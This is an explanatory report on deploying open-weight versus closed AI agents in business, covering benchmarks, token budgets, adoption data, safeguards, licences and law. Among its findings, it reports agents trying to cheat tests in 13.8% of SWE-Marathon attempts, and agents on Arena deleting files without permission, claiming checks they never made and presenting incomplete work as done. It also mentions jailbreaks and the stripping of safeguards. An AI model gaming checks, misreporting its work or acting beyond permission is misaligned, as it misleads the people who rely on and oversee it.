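GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, only 1.4 times GLM-5.2's score, but its 78.0% on PortBench was 5 times GLM-5.2's score. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain these results, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

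Training could explain the pattern even without leaked answers. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on thousands of real bugs. If GLM-5.2 was trained similarly, it had practised work very like the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, and perhaps had much less practice at rebuilding a whole program. Practice at fixing bugs would still help a company with a backlog of ordinary ones, but the PortBench score is more relevant to a company with unusual work.

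An open-weight model that nearly matches a closed one on a public benchmark can fall far behind when the tasks are new. *Your Benchmark Measures a Sprint. Your Agent Runs a Marathon* (Floyd) cites Z.ai's release notes, in which GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Opus 4.8 scored 85.0%. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has 74 new tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 5.1%, Opus 4.8 scored 21.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4%. Opus 4.8's odds of completing a task were about 1.3 times those of GLM-5.2 on version 2.1 and about 5 times on version 3.0. GLM-5.2's familiarity with the old tasks is one possible cause of the wider gap. Others are that the new tasks were much harder and that GLM-5.2 ran inside Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic builds for its own models.

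K3.1 Pro's first place on version 4.0 suggests that open-weight models have since closed this gap. However, version 4.0 is mostly a revision of version 3.0, whose tasks were available to developers before K3.1 Pro came out. Two tasks were removed for version 4.0 because their solutions had become public. There is no evidence that Moonshot trained on the tasks, and developers of closed models had the same opportunity, but K3.1 Pro's score doesn't establish how well it would do on new tasks.

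Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code then rose by 12.1%. That increase is larger than many of the gaps people cite between open and closed models.

### Longer jobs and longer texts

SWE-Marathon consists of 20 programming jobs that each take several hours. An average attempt uses about 27 million tokens. Opus 4.8 completed 26% of the jobs and GLM-5.2 completed 13%. Floyd presents this gap as a warning to anyone who had seen the two models nearly tied on shorter tests. But GPT-5.5, which is also closed, completed only 12%, so closed models did not consistently outscore open ones. GLM-5.2's predecessor completed 1%. Because there are only 20 jobs, each extra job that a model completes on every attempt raises its score by five points.

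Floyd attributes the wider gap to errors compounding over many steps. This is plausible and fits AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 lagged further on the simulated network than on short tasks. These figures may already be out of date for the strongest open-weight models, because Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated network attack (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

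The time horizon would be a more direct measure. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the main source of these estimates. The newest open-weight model in its update log, which runs to May 2026, is Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. There appears to be no comparable estimate for GLM-5.2, K3 or K3.1 Pro.

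This serious gap in the evidence has practical causes. METR keeps some of its tasks private, so it needs a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, and a full evaluation usually takes one to two weeks. Its tasks also can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. When METR last compared a group of Chinese models, it found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 releases matched the leading models of late 2024.

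The closest recent substitute covers only hacking. Lyptus Research measured time horizons on 291 offensive security tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best closed models reached about three hours, and open models trailed them by about 5.7 months. The horizon has also been doubling about every 5.7 months, so that lag would mean open models can handle tasks roughly half as long. Whether this holds for accounting or customer service is unknown.

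An agent on a long job must also keep its place in a long text. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested this with simple but tedious work. Models had to process every record in a list, for example by adding up numbers, sorting identifiers, looking up codes or rearranging a table. The input and required output together ranged from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each model processed 240 documents at each length.

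Accuracy per record fell by 62.8% on average between the shortest and longest documents. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91% to 55%. Companies often need every record in a document to be right. DeepSeek V4 Flash met that standard on only 41 of the 240 longest documents, or 17%, and the next best model, which has 122 billion parameters, met it on 11. Four of the seven models that took the full test met it on none.

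When sorting identifiers, models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong items. They were still following the instruction but had lost their place in the records. Removing the record numbers cut accuracy on sorting and look-up by about two-thirds at the longest length. Willette and colleagues therefore advise numbering the records, saving output in chunks and splitting up large jobs. Deployers can do all of this without changing the model.

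These results probably overstate the problem for a well-built agent, because the researchers turned reasoning off and gave the models no tools. An agent with a command line could write a short program to sort the identifiers reliably. The results also don't show whether closed models do better, because they often declined the task or stopped early in pilot runs. The test does show that a model that accepts 128,000 tokens won't necessarily process all of them correctly. This matters most for work that a program can't easily do, such as judging each of a thousand complaints.

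### When the budget decides the score

Every agent benchmark limits how many turns or tokens an agent may use, and the limit can change the result. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a test based on a security engineer's work. The agent reads a report on a hacking campaign, finds the logs that would record such an attack, and writes a rule to detect it. The final rule accounts for 65% of the score. Garg and colleagues ran 19 open-weight and 7 closed models on the same 50 tasks.

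The benchmark's published limit is 70 messages per task. An agent that reaches the limit scores zero for the whole task, even if it had done some steps correctly. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks. Its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when the researchers raised the limit, so the original score partly measured how quickly the model finished.

With up to 300 messages, the small open-weight model GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69. This lead may not be real, because GLM-5.3-flash's result comes from a run with a lower limit, in which the researchers repeated only the two attempts that had run out of messages. Repeating only the attempts that went badly can inflate a model's score, and GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70 in a complete run at 300 messages. Garg and colleagues claim only that the leading open-weight and closed models are level, which the data support.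 The model calls for all 50 tasks cost $2 for GLM-5.3-flash and $50 for Opus 5, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The benchmark limits the number of messages regardless of what each one costs, which puts cheap models that need many messages at a disadvantage. A company will also want to limit its agents, but it can set the limit by cost. GLM-5.3-flash costs about four cents per task here, so letting it run for several times as many messages would still be cheap.

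Larger budgets help closed models too. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from two million to ten million tokens. But thezvi notes that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort for its published scores, where it typically used many more tokens than closed models do in similar tests. Without knowing the token budget behind a score, a deployer can tell little about what the same result would cost.

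### From a pass rate to a business decision

Cheaper tokens don't always make an agent cheaper overall. For its *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard*, Vals AI ran many models in the same harness and recorded the cost of each test. Kimi K3 scored 80.9% at $0.34 per test, and Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% at $0.50. Opus 5.5 costs 16 cents more per attempt and succeeds 6.7 percentage points more often. If a finished task is worth *V* and a failure does damage *L*, the higher success rate is worth the extra cost when *V* + *L* exceeds about $2.40. Almost any task that would otherwise take a professional's time exceeds that amount.

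Closed models can also be cheap. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79.0% in the same test at $0.05. For some other jobs, the open-weight model is clearly better value. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These prices are for models running on someone else's machines. A company that runs its own hardware pays for it even when the agent is idle.

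Benchmarks also leave out most of the work of checking results. Their tasks come with an automatic test of whether the agent succeeded, but a company often has to pay a person to find out. Failures that look like successes take the longest to spot. In SWE-Marathon, agents tried to cheat on the test in 13.8% of attempts. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

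A pass rate also doesn't show how bad the failures are. An agent that stops and reports that it can't finish the task scores zero, the same as one that deletes the records it was supposed to update. The difference doesn't matter in a benchmark's disposable environment, but in a company's own systems it can determine whether the agent is worth using. Two models with identical scores could differ greatly in how much harm their failures do, and none of the benchmarks here would show it.

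Finally, a model has to work with the company's systems, and the choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested closed models on 330 tasks in ServiceNow, a program companies use to manage internal requests. With a ready-made set of 83 tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11.5% of the tasks, because the tools didn't cover many of the operations the tasks required. When the researchers gave it a command line and let it write its own requests to ServiceNow, it completed 73.6%. Missing tools would limit an open-weight model in the same way, and a company might wrongly blame the model.

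A company can learn more from a trial on its own tasks than from a leaderboard, but the trial needs more tasks than one might expect. In the earlier example, each failure costs $1,000 and the agent must succeed about 93% of the time to break even. Even with no mistakes, the agent would have to complete 42 representative tasks before the company could be 95% confident that its success rate is above 93%.

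## What records of business use show

Records of use show which jobs people give to agents, how they react to the results, and whether they keep using a model. By late 2026, large companies were using open-weight models for much of their routine work. It is much harder to tell from these records how often that work goes wrong, and many of the figures come from companies with products to sell.

### Agent Arena

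Arena, a company that ranks AI models using data from visitors to its website, began ranking agents in June 2026. Visitors give an agent a job, such as writing code or researching a question, and Arena's software picks the model at random. Every model therefore gets a similar mix of users and jobs, so differences in the results too large to be chance come from the models. If users chose the model, they might save their hardest jobs for the strongest one and make it look worse than it is.

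Arena originally used five signals:

- whether the user clicked to approve or disapprove of the result;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints;
- whether the agent fixed what the user asked it to correct;
- how many further commands the agent needed to recover from a command-line error it had caused;
- whether it called a tool that doesn't exist.

A model's score on each signal is its average result minus the average across all models, with every model counting equally. Its "net improvement" is the mean of these scores. A score of +4% on user approval means users approve roughly four more tasks per hundred than they do for a typical model on the site.

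Kimi K3.1 Pro had a net improvement of +5.1% across more than 17,500 sessions, up from +0.9% for Kimi K3 (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). It ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena and 13th overall. For a rough sense of scale, scores in Arena's June ranking ranged from −25.1% to +10.7%, though the pool of models has changed since then.

K3.1 Pro's thirteenth place is worse than its result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it tied with the best closed models. One possible reason is that benchmark tasks are fully specified, while real users leave out details and change their minds.

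K3.1 Pro improved most at handling command-line errors, from K3's −4.5% to +7.9%. It scored +3.9% on user approval, only fourth among open-weight models. A company that cares mainly about finished jobs might therefore prefer a model that ranks lower overall. 问舟 doesn't report K3.1 Pro's score for calling non-existent tools, but if Arena was still averaging the five signals equally, that score must have been about average.

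Most of these jobs are fairly short. In one week that Arena described, sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, and fewer than 3% had very long chains of calls. The users are visitors to a public website, so the ranking doesn't show how well a model would work with a company's own tools and data. Arena revised its signals on 18 November, so later scores may not be comparable with K3.1 Pro's.

A user can also approve work that is wrong. Arena found that agents sometimes present a job as complete instead of pointing out that part of it is missing. It now scores such behaviour separately, in an index that covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions. The index uses three signals, which Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena reports that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks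 they never made.

### Downloads, tokens and spending

By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes Qwen as the largest model family on the site. The count shows that many people find Qwen worth adapting, but it does not separate hobbyists' experiments from systems that serve millions of customers.

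Routing services come closer to measuring use. They pass customers' requests to many models and count the tokens. Gillin reports that the open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's service rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. On OpenRouter, another routing service, eight of the top ten models by tokens were open-weight.

Token counts overstate the share of company spending that goes to cheap models. If open-weight models cost a twentieth as much per token as closed ones, roughly the ratio in LangChain's price comparison, then open-weight models with 56% of the tokens would receive only about 6% of the spending. Customers of routing services are also unusually likely to shop around, since a company that uses only one developer's models can buy from that developer directly.

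Spending data show a much smaller shift. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, an August article in Fortune, cites figures from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. In July, 6.1% of those that paid for AI paid a model-serving platform (the usual way to rent access to open-weight models), up from 4.5% in January. Also in July, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found that open-weight models had not yet reduced spending with either company.

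Ramp's figures miss companies that download a model for free and run it on their own machines or ordinary rented ones. Figures from Ollama, which makes software for running models locally, can overstate business use. Its chief executive, Morgan (2026), says in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models* that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama installed on desktops, but a company would count even if only one employee had installed it to try it out.

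### The House chairs' report

Some of the most detailed public evidence about named companies comes from a political investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November 2026.

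Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid no Chinese developer, which supports the chairs' point that spending data are a poor measure of use.

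Work on this scale is better evidence of usefulness than a download, because the company pays for computing and staff and would presumably stop if the model weren't worth the expense. But these figures don't include error rates, and summarising a call is a much shorter task than the ones that test a long-running agent.

Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A company can therefore run a Chinese model inside an American product without knowing it.

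The chairs worry most about dependence. They compare the models to network equipment from China's Huawei. American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment. They argue that an AI model could be even harder to remove, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss.

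DoorDash's evidence fits the comparison only partly. The company estimated that replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses. A company under investigation has a reason to say that switching is easy. Still, a deployer that has downloaded a model can keep running it while looking for a replacement if the developer changes its terms for newer versions.

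Some of the security argument is about attackers rather than the companies that use the models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars. It also cites public reports that the attackers who broke into several South Korean financial institutions used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Both concerns are serious, but keeping Chinese models out of American companies would not stop attackers from downloading them.

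*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. The chairs want an American open-weight programme, systematic tests of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers know which models are inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This is narrower than a general ban. American companies are currently allowed to use the models, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot.

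### Why companies choose open weights

The House committee chairs themselves accept that companies have practical reasons for using Chinese AI. Their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), mentions competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation.

Cost is the most common reason for choosing open-weight models. Morgan describes a financial technology company that used up 60% of its annual budget in the first three months of a contract for a closed model. It then sent most of its engineering work to open-weight models, kept closed ones for complex problems, and cut its token costs by 30%. However, 85% of the original spending came from engineers who defaulted to the most expensive models, so moving those engineers to a cheaper closed model might also have saved money. Morgan's company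 benefits when customers choose open models.

Control over data is another advantage, but a company that rents access to a model has to choose the host carefully. Morgan warns that some hosts charge less in exchange for the right to train on customers' data, and that a coding agent could end up using one that no developer chose. Airbnb's arrangement is safer in this respect. According to IANS, the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the servers are American.

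Companies can also retrain the weights. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters adapted a Qwen model for document review it had previously done with Claude. This is fairly strong evidence that the company saw value in the switch, because it made the effort to replace a closed model that already worked. The legal technology company Harvey trained its Tenet model from Kimi K3 and says Tenet beat leading closed models on complex legal tasks, though Harvey is judging its own product.

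Such projects are still uncommon. The research firm Forrester calls the flow of retrained models "a relative trickle" and notes that ServiceNow has stopped updating its own model in favour of other companies' models.

Finally, companies want to avoid relying on a single supplier. Forrester suggests keeping a self-hosted model as a backup in case a cloud service fails. This works best when the model is easy to swap. DoorDash's six-month estimate shows that a company can also come to depend on a model it runs itself.

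### Investigating a break-in with GLM-5.2

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. To work out what the agents had done, the company needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

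The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Agents using the model reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. The credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. In its own account, Hugging Face describes using the model only for the analysis afterwards. A separate AI-assisted monitoring system detected the attack, and the company doesn't name the model that system used.

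This is good evidence that self-hosting can make a model available for legitimate work that a closed provider's filters block. The evidence on quality is weaker, because Hugging Face did not publish a comparison with a human analysis or a count of the model's mistakes. It also has an interest in promoting open-weight models, because its business is hosting them. It advises other companies to choose and check a model before an emergency, which is sensible because a company needs to know whether a model misreads logs before relying on it during an attack.

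### Preparing survey data without the cloud

Researchers who use health records or surveys are often not allowed to send information about individuals to an outside AI service. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could prepare such data using models small enough for consumer hardware. They used data from Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. They checked the agents' work against known answers rather than recording routine use, so their results can show how often the work was right, which adoption figures can't.

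Each agent received raw survey files, descriptions of the variables and detailed instructions. It wrote a program in the statistical language R, ran it and tried to fix any errors. The researchers then compared the resulting data cell by cell with a version that experienced people had prepared. The 20 tasks covered 102 variables, and each model tried every task three times.

The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, fully completed 75% of the tasks and got 86% of the variables right. It can run in compressed form on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A categorical variable counted as correct if 95% of its cells matched, which is a slightly forgiving standard. Results depended heavily on the task. Most models handled sex and ethnicity well, but none ever fully completed housing tenure, which uses categories specific to the survey.

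Accuracy also dropped when the researchers specified only the variables and categories they wanted, without the detailed steps. The best model then got 63% of the variables it produced right. Much of the drop came from different ways of coding missing answers. A research team would therefore have to write out many of its decisions before handing over the work.

The weakest model to produce usable output, Ministral 3 14B, made mistakes that were easy to miss. In the income data, it labelled some missing values "1" instead of "−1". The program ran without warnings and the table looked normal. But when the researchers analysed the data, people who had been in paid work at 19 appeared to have incomes about £11 higher at 32 than those who hadn't, instead of about £39 lower. With Gemma's data, all three comparisons the researchers ran for income and all three for body mass matched the correct results.

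Nixon and colleagues recommend using the models to write first drafts that a researcher then checks. Even the best model left a quarter of the tasks incomplete or wrong, and without correct versions to compare against, a researcher would have to review every task to find them. Running the model locally keeps the data private, but whether the agent saves any time depends largely on how long the review takes.

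## What the deployer takes over from the developer

A research team that runs a model itself to keep its survey data private also takes over the safety work that a closed model's developer would do. When a company rents an open-weight model from a shared host, the host may do some of this work, but that isn't guaranteed. Microsoft hosts some models that it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones. Its documentation states that it has not evaluated these models and leaves safety testing to the customer, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security policy proposal on Chinese models.

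| Function | Closed model | Open-weight model on a shared host | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Developer | Developer | Developer, but the deployer can change them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer; deployer can add its own | Host if it offers them, otherwise deployer | Deployer |
| Monitoring for misuse | Developer, across all its customers | Host if it chooses to, and deployer | Deployer |
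| Account checks | Developer checks customers; deployer checks its own users | Host checks customers; deployer checks its own users | Deployer |
| Patches | Developer | Developer publishes, host installs | Developer may publish, deployer installs |
| Withdrawing a bad version | Developer | Host | Deployer |
| Incident reporting | Developer and deployer | Host and deployer | Deployer |
| Evaluation before an update | Developer; deployer for its own tasks | Deployer, sometimes host | Deployer |

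### Refusals on their own

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals with 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals). The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which an agent tries to turn a known flaw in Chrome's code engine into a working attack. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. The tasks were not framed as openly malicious, and security staff do the same work legitimately. The model's refusals therefore seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what the work could be used for.

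A model may agree to a task and still fail to complete it. Across all 41 ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 38.1%. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese models.

For the refusal tests, CAISI ran the closed models with their developers' filters on and GLM-5.2 with no filters, as if it were self-hosted. That is a fair comparison for a company choosing between them, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in refusals comes from training and how much from the filters.

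These tests measured only attempts to get round the refusals with prompts. CAISI (2026) states in its summary of the assessment that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts. A deployer therefore needs to know where its copy came from, because someone may have altered it without changing its name, and even well-meant further training can affect safety.

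### The rest of the work

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that reads each request or answer and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. A self-hosting company can run one, but it has to decide what to block. A public chatbot needs stricter settings than a model used by a security team. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 after strict filters stopped closed models from reading its attack log, and it would have gained nothing if it had put the same filters in front of GLM-5.2. An agent also needs a check on its tool calls, since it can issue a damaging command without writing anything alarming to the user.

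Monitoring can catch patterns that a filter misses because it checks one message at a time. The developer of a closed model sees traffic from many customers, so it may notice the same attack coming from several accounts. A self-hosting company sees only its own traffic. But if someone reads the logs, the company can find out which employee made a request and whether the agent needed the file it opened for its job, which an outside developer usually can't.

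OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. A company that hosts its own model controls access through its own login system instead. It has to decide who may use the model and who may replace the weights file, since replacing the file also replaces the safeguards trained into it.

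An open-weight model gets harder to patch as copies of it multiply. The download page for Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* lists 37 compressed versions of the model and three that others have trained further. According to *GLM-5.3*, an account of the release by the Italian technology firm noze, people had downloaded one publisher's compressed files more than 74,000 times by 2 September, days after the release. If Z.ai corrected a fault in the original, none of those files would change. A deployer needs to record exactly which file it runs and, when it updates, should keep the previous version in case the new one is worse.

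Developers of open-weight models also don't learn of failures automatically. If an agent built on GLM-5.2 deletes records at one company, Z.ai and other users find out only if that company tells them. The developer of a closed model can look for the same fault in requests to its own servers, if its agreements with customers allow that.

Before an update, the deployer should test the exact version it plans to run. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its weights rounded to eight bits because Z.ai appears to serve the model that way. The deployer should also check the settings, because GLM-5.3 uses its maximum level of reasoning by default, which could raise the cost of a simple job.

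An update can also bring abilities the company didn't ask for. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and a company might install it just to get better code. But on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in attacking flawed software, GLM-5.3 solved 130 with the longer of two time limits and GLM-5.2 solved 39. An agent that does something its owner didn't intend could therefore do more damage after the upgrade, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

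### What developers can do before release

A developer's last chance to limit an open-weight model comes before it publishes the weights. Moonshot AI found that K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during its later training. It traced the rise to security material mixed into the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

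Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version without the cuts and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the gain over K3.

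This is useful evidence because it isolates the effect of the removed material better than a comparison between different models would. It also suggests that a developer can't easily separate hacking from general programming skill. A model that can find and fix a fault in a large program already has much of what it needs to exploit one.

The 81% is harder to interpret, because Moonshot's test may be easier than the public ones. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, all of which required the agent to run code of its choosing. In a joint evaluation by the American and British institutes, K3 achieved this on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

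Moonshot said it did not want open weights to extend what AI can do at hacking. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This assurance is weaker than it seems, because those closed models have filters and account checks, and a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro has neither. One developer's restraint also achieves little if its rivals don't follow. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, higher than the trimmed K3.1 Pro.

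Z.ai instead delayed its release of GLM-5.3. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, but according to the model card, its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

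Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation, during which selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the release of the full model's weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). noze gives 25 August for both the full model and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. That may be the release date of Flash alone, because DeepLearning.AI's article describes Flash's weights as already out and the full model's as still to come.

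A two-week delay gives defenders a head start, but that is little time for software makers to write fixes and for their customers to install them. By Z.ai's count, its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws by the day of the announcement, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. It's also unclear whether the safety evaluation changed the model. The model card gives hacking scores but doesn't report the evaluation's findings or describe any safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it couldn't control how people modified or used them.

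### What the licences require

Licences for these models restrict companies that sell access to them far more than companies that use them. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the extra condition in the Kimi K2 licence, and Just Security describes the one in the K3 licence. Noze and DeepLearning.AI's article report the conditions for the GLM models.

| Model | Who has an extra obligation | Obligation |
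|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | A company using it in a product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the name "Kimi K2" in the product |
| Kimi K3 | A company that sells access to models and has over $20 million in revenue in 12 months | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash | None (standard MIT licence) | None |
| GLM-5.3 | A company that sells access to models and has over $10 billion in revenue in 12 months | Pass a security review by Z.ai |

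The GLM-5.3 clause doesn't cover a company that builds the model into a finished product for its customers, or one that only passes requests to someone else's host, so most deployers can ignore it. But a very large cloud company can't know in advance what it would have to show, because Z.ai decides what the review covers.

Kimi K3's clause applies to much smaller hosts and can affect their customers indirectly. Just Security points out that a big American provider would need an agreement with Moonshot before offering K3 as a managed service, and that the provider's customers might never see the terms. A company that rents K3 this way should ask whether the host has such an agreement and what would happen if it ended.

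None of these conditions makes the developer responsible for what the model does at a customer's company. The MIT licence provides software "as is", without any warranty, and disclaims the authors' liability. A company that pays for a closed model can try to negotiate support or compensation in its contract with the supplier, but one that downloads an MIT-licensed model for free has no supplier to negotiate with.

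### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer uses an AI system in its work. Most of a deployer's duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. For these uses, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch for problems, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

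Under the Act's original text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check the current timetable.

Under the EU AI Act, a company can become a provider without training a model. If it turns a general-purpose model into a system for screening job applicants, the Act treats it as the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. These duties apply whether the underlying model is open or closed, but a company that builds on downloaded weights may have less documentation from the developer.

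Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Training Kimi K3 probably took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 104 billion active parameters reaches 10²⁵ after about 16 trillion tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model, which is much smaller than K3, was trained on 17 trillion.

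Retraining a model rarely makes a company responsible for all of it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. Salesforce's retraining of Nvidia's model on five servers almost certainly used far less than a third.

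The main American state laws on advanced AI regulate the companies that train it. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers but requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. A company that only downloads and runs a model isn't the kind of developer these laws describe.

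The two laws may not cover the developers of many open-weight models either. By the same rule of thumb, training K3 would pass 10²⁶ operations only after about 160 trillion tokens, and training GLM-5.2, which has 40 billion active parameters, only after about 400 trillion. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, well below California's threshold for publishing a framework. Z.ai may therefore have no duty under either law to publish a safety framework or report an incident involving GLM-5.2. Laws on privacy, discrimination and contracts still apply to what a deployer's agent does.

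### The July 2026 letter and its critics

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off an argument about whether the United States should restrict open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against restrictions. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or tools to companies that run open-weight models, and others, such as DoorDash, use the models heavily.

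The letter's case for deployers is mainly about control. Its reasons, such as keeping data in-house and not depending on one supplier, are the same ones given by companies that have chosen open weights. A company can also keep using the exact version it tested for as long as it has machines to run it. This matters most for long jobs, where small losses of accuracy add up.

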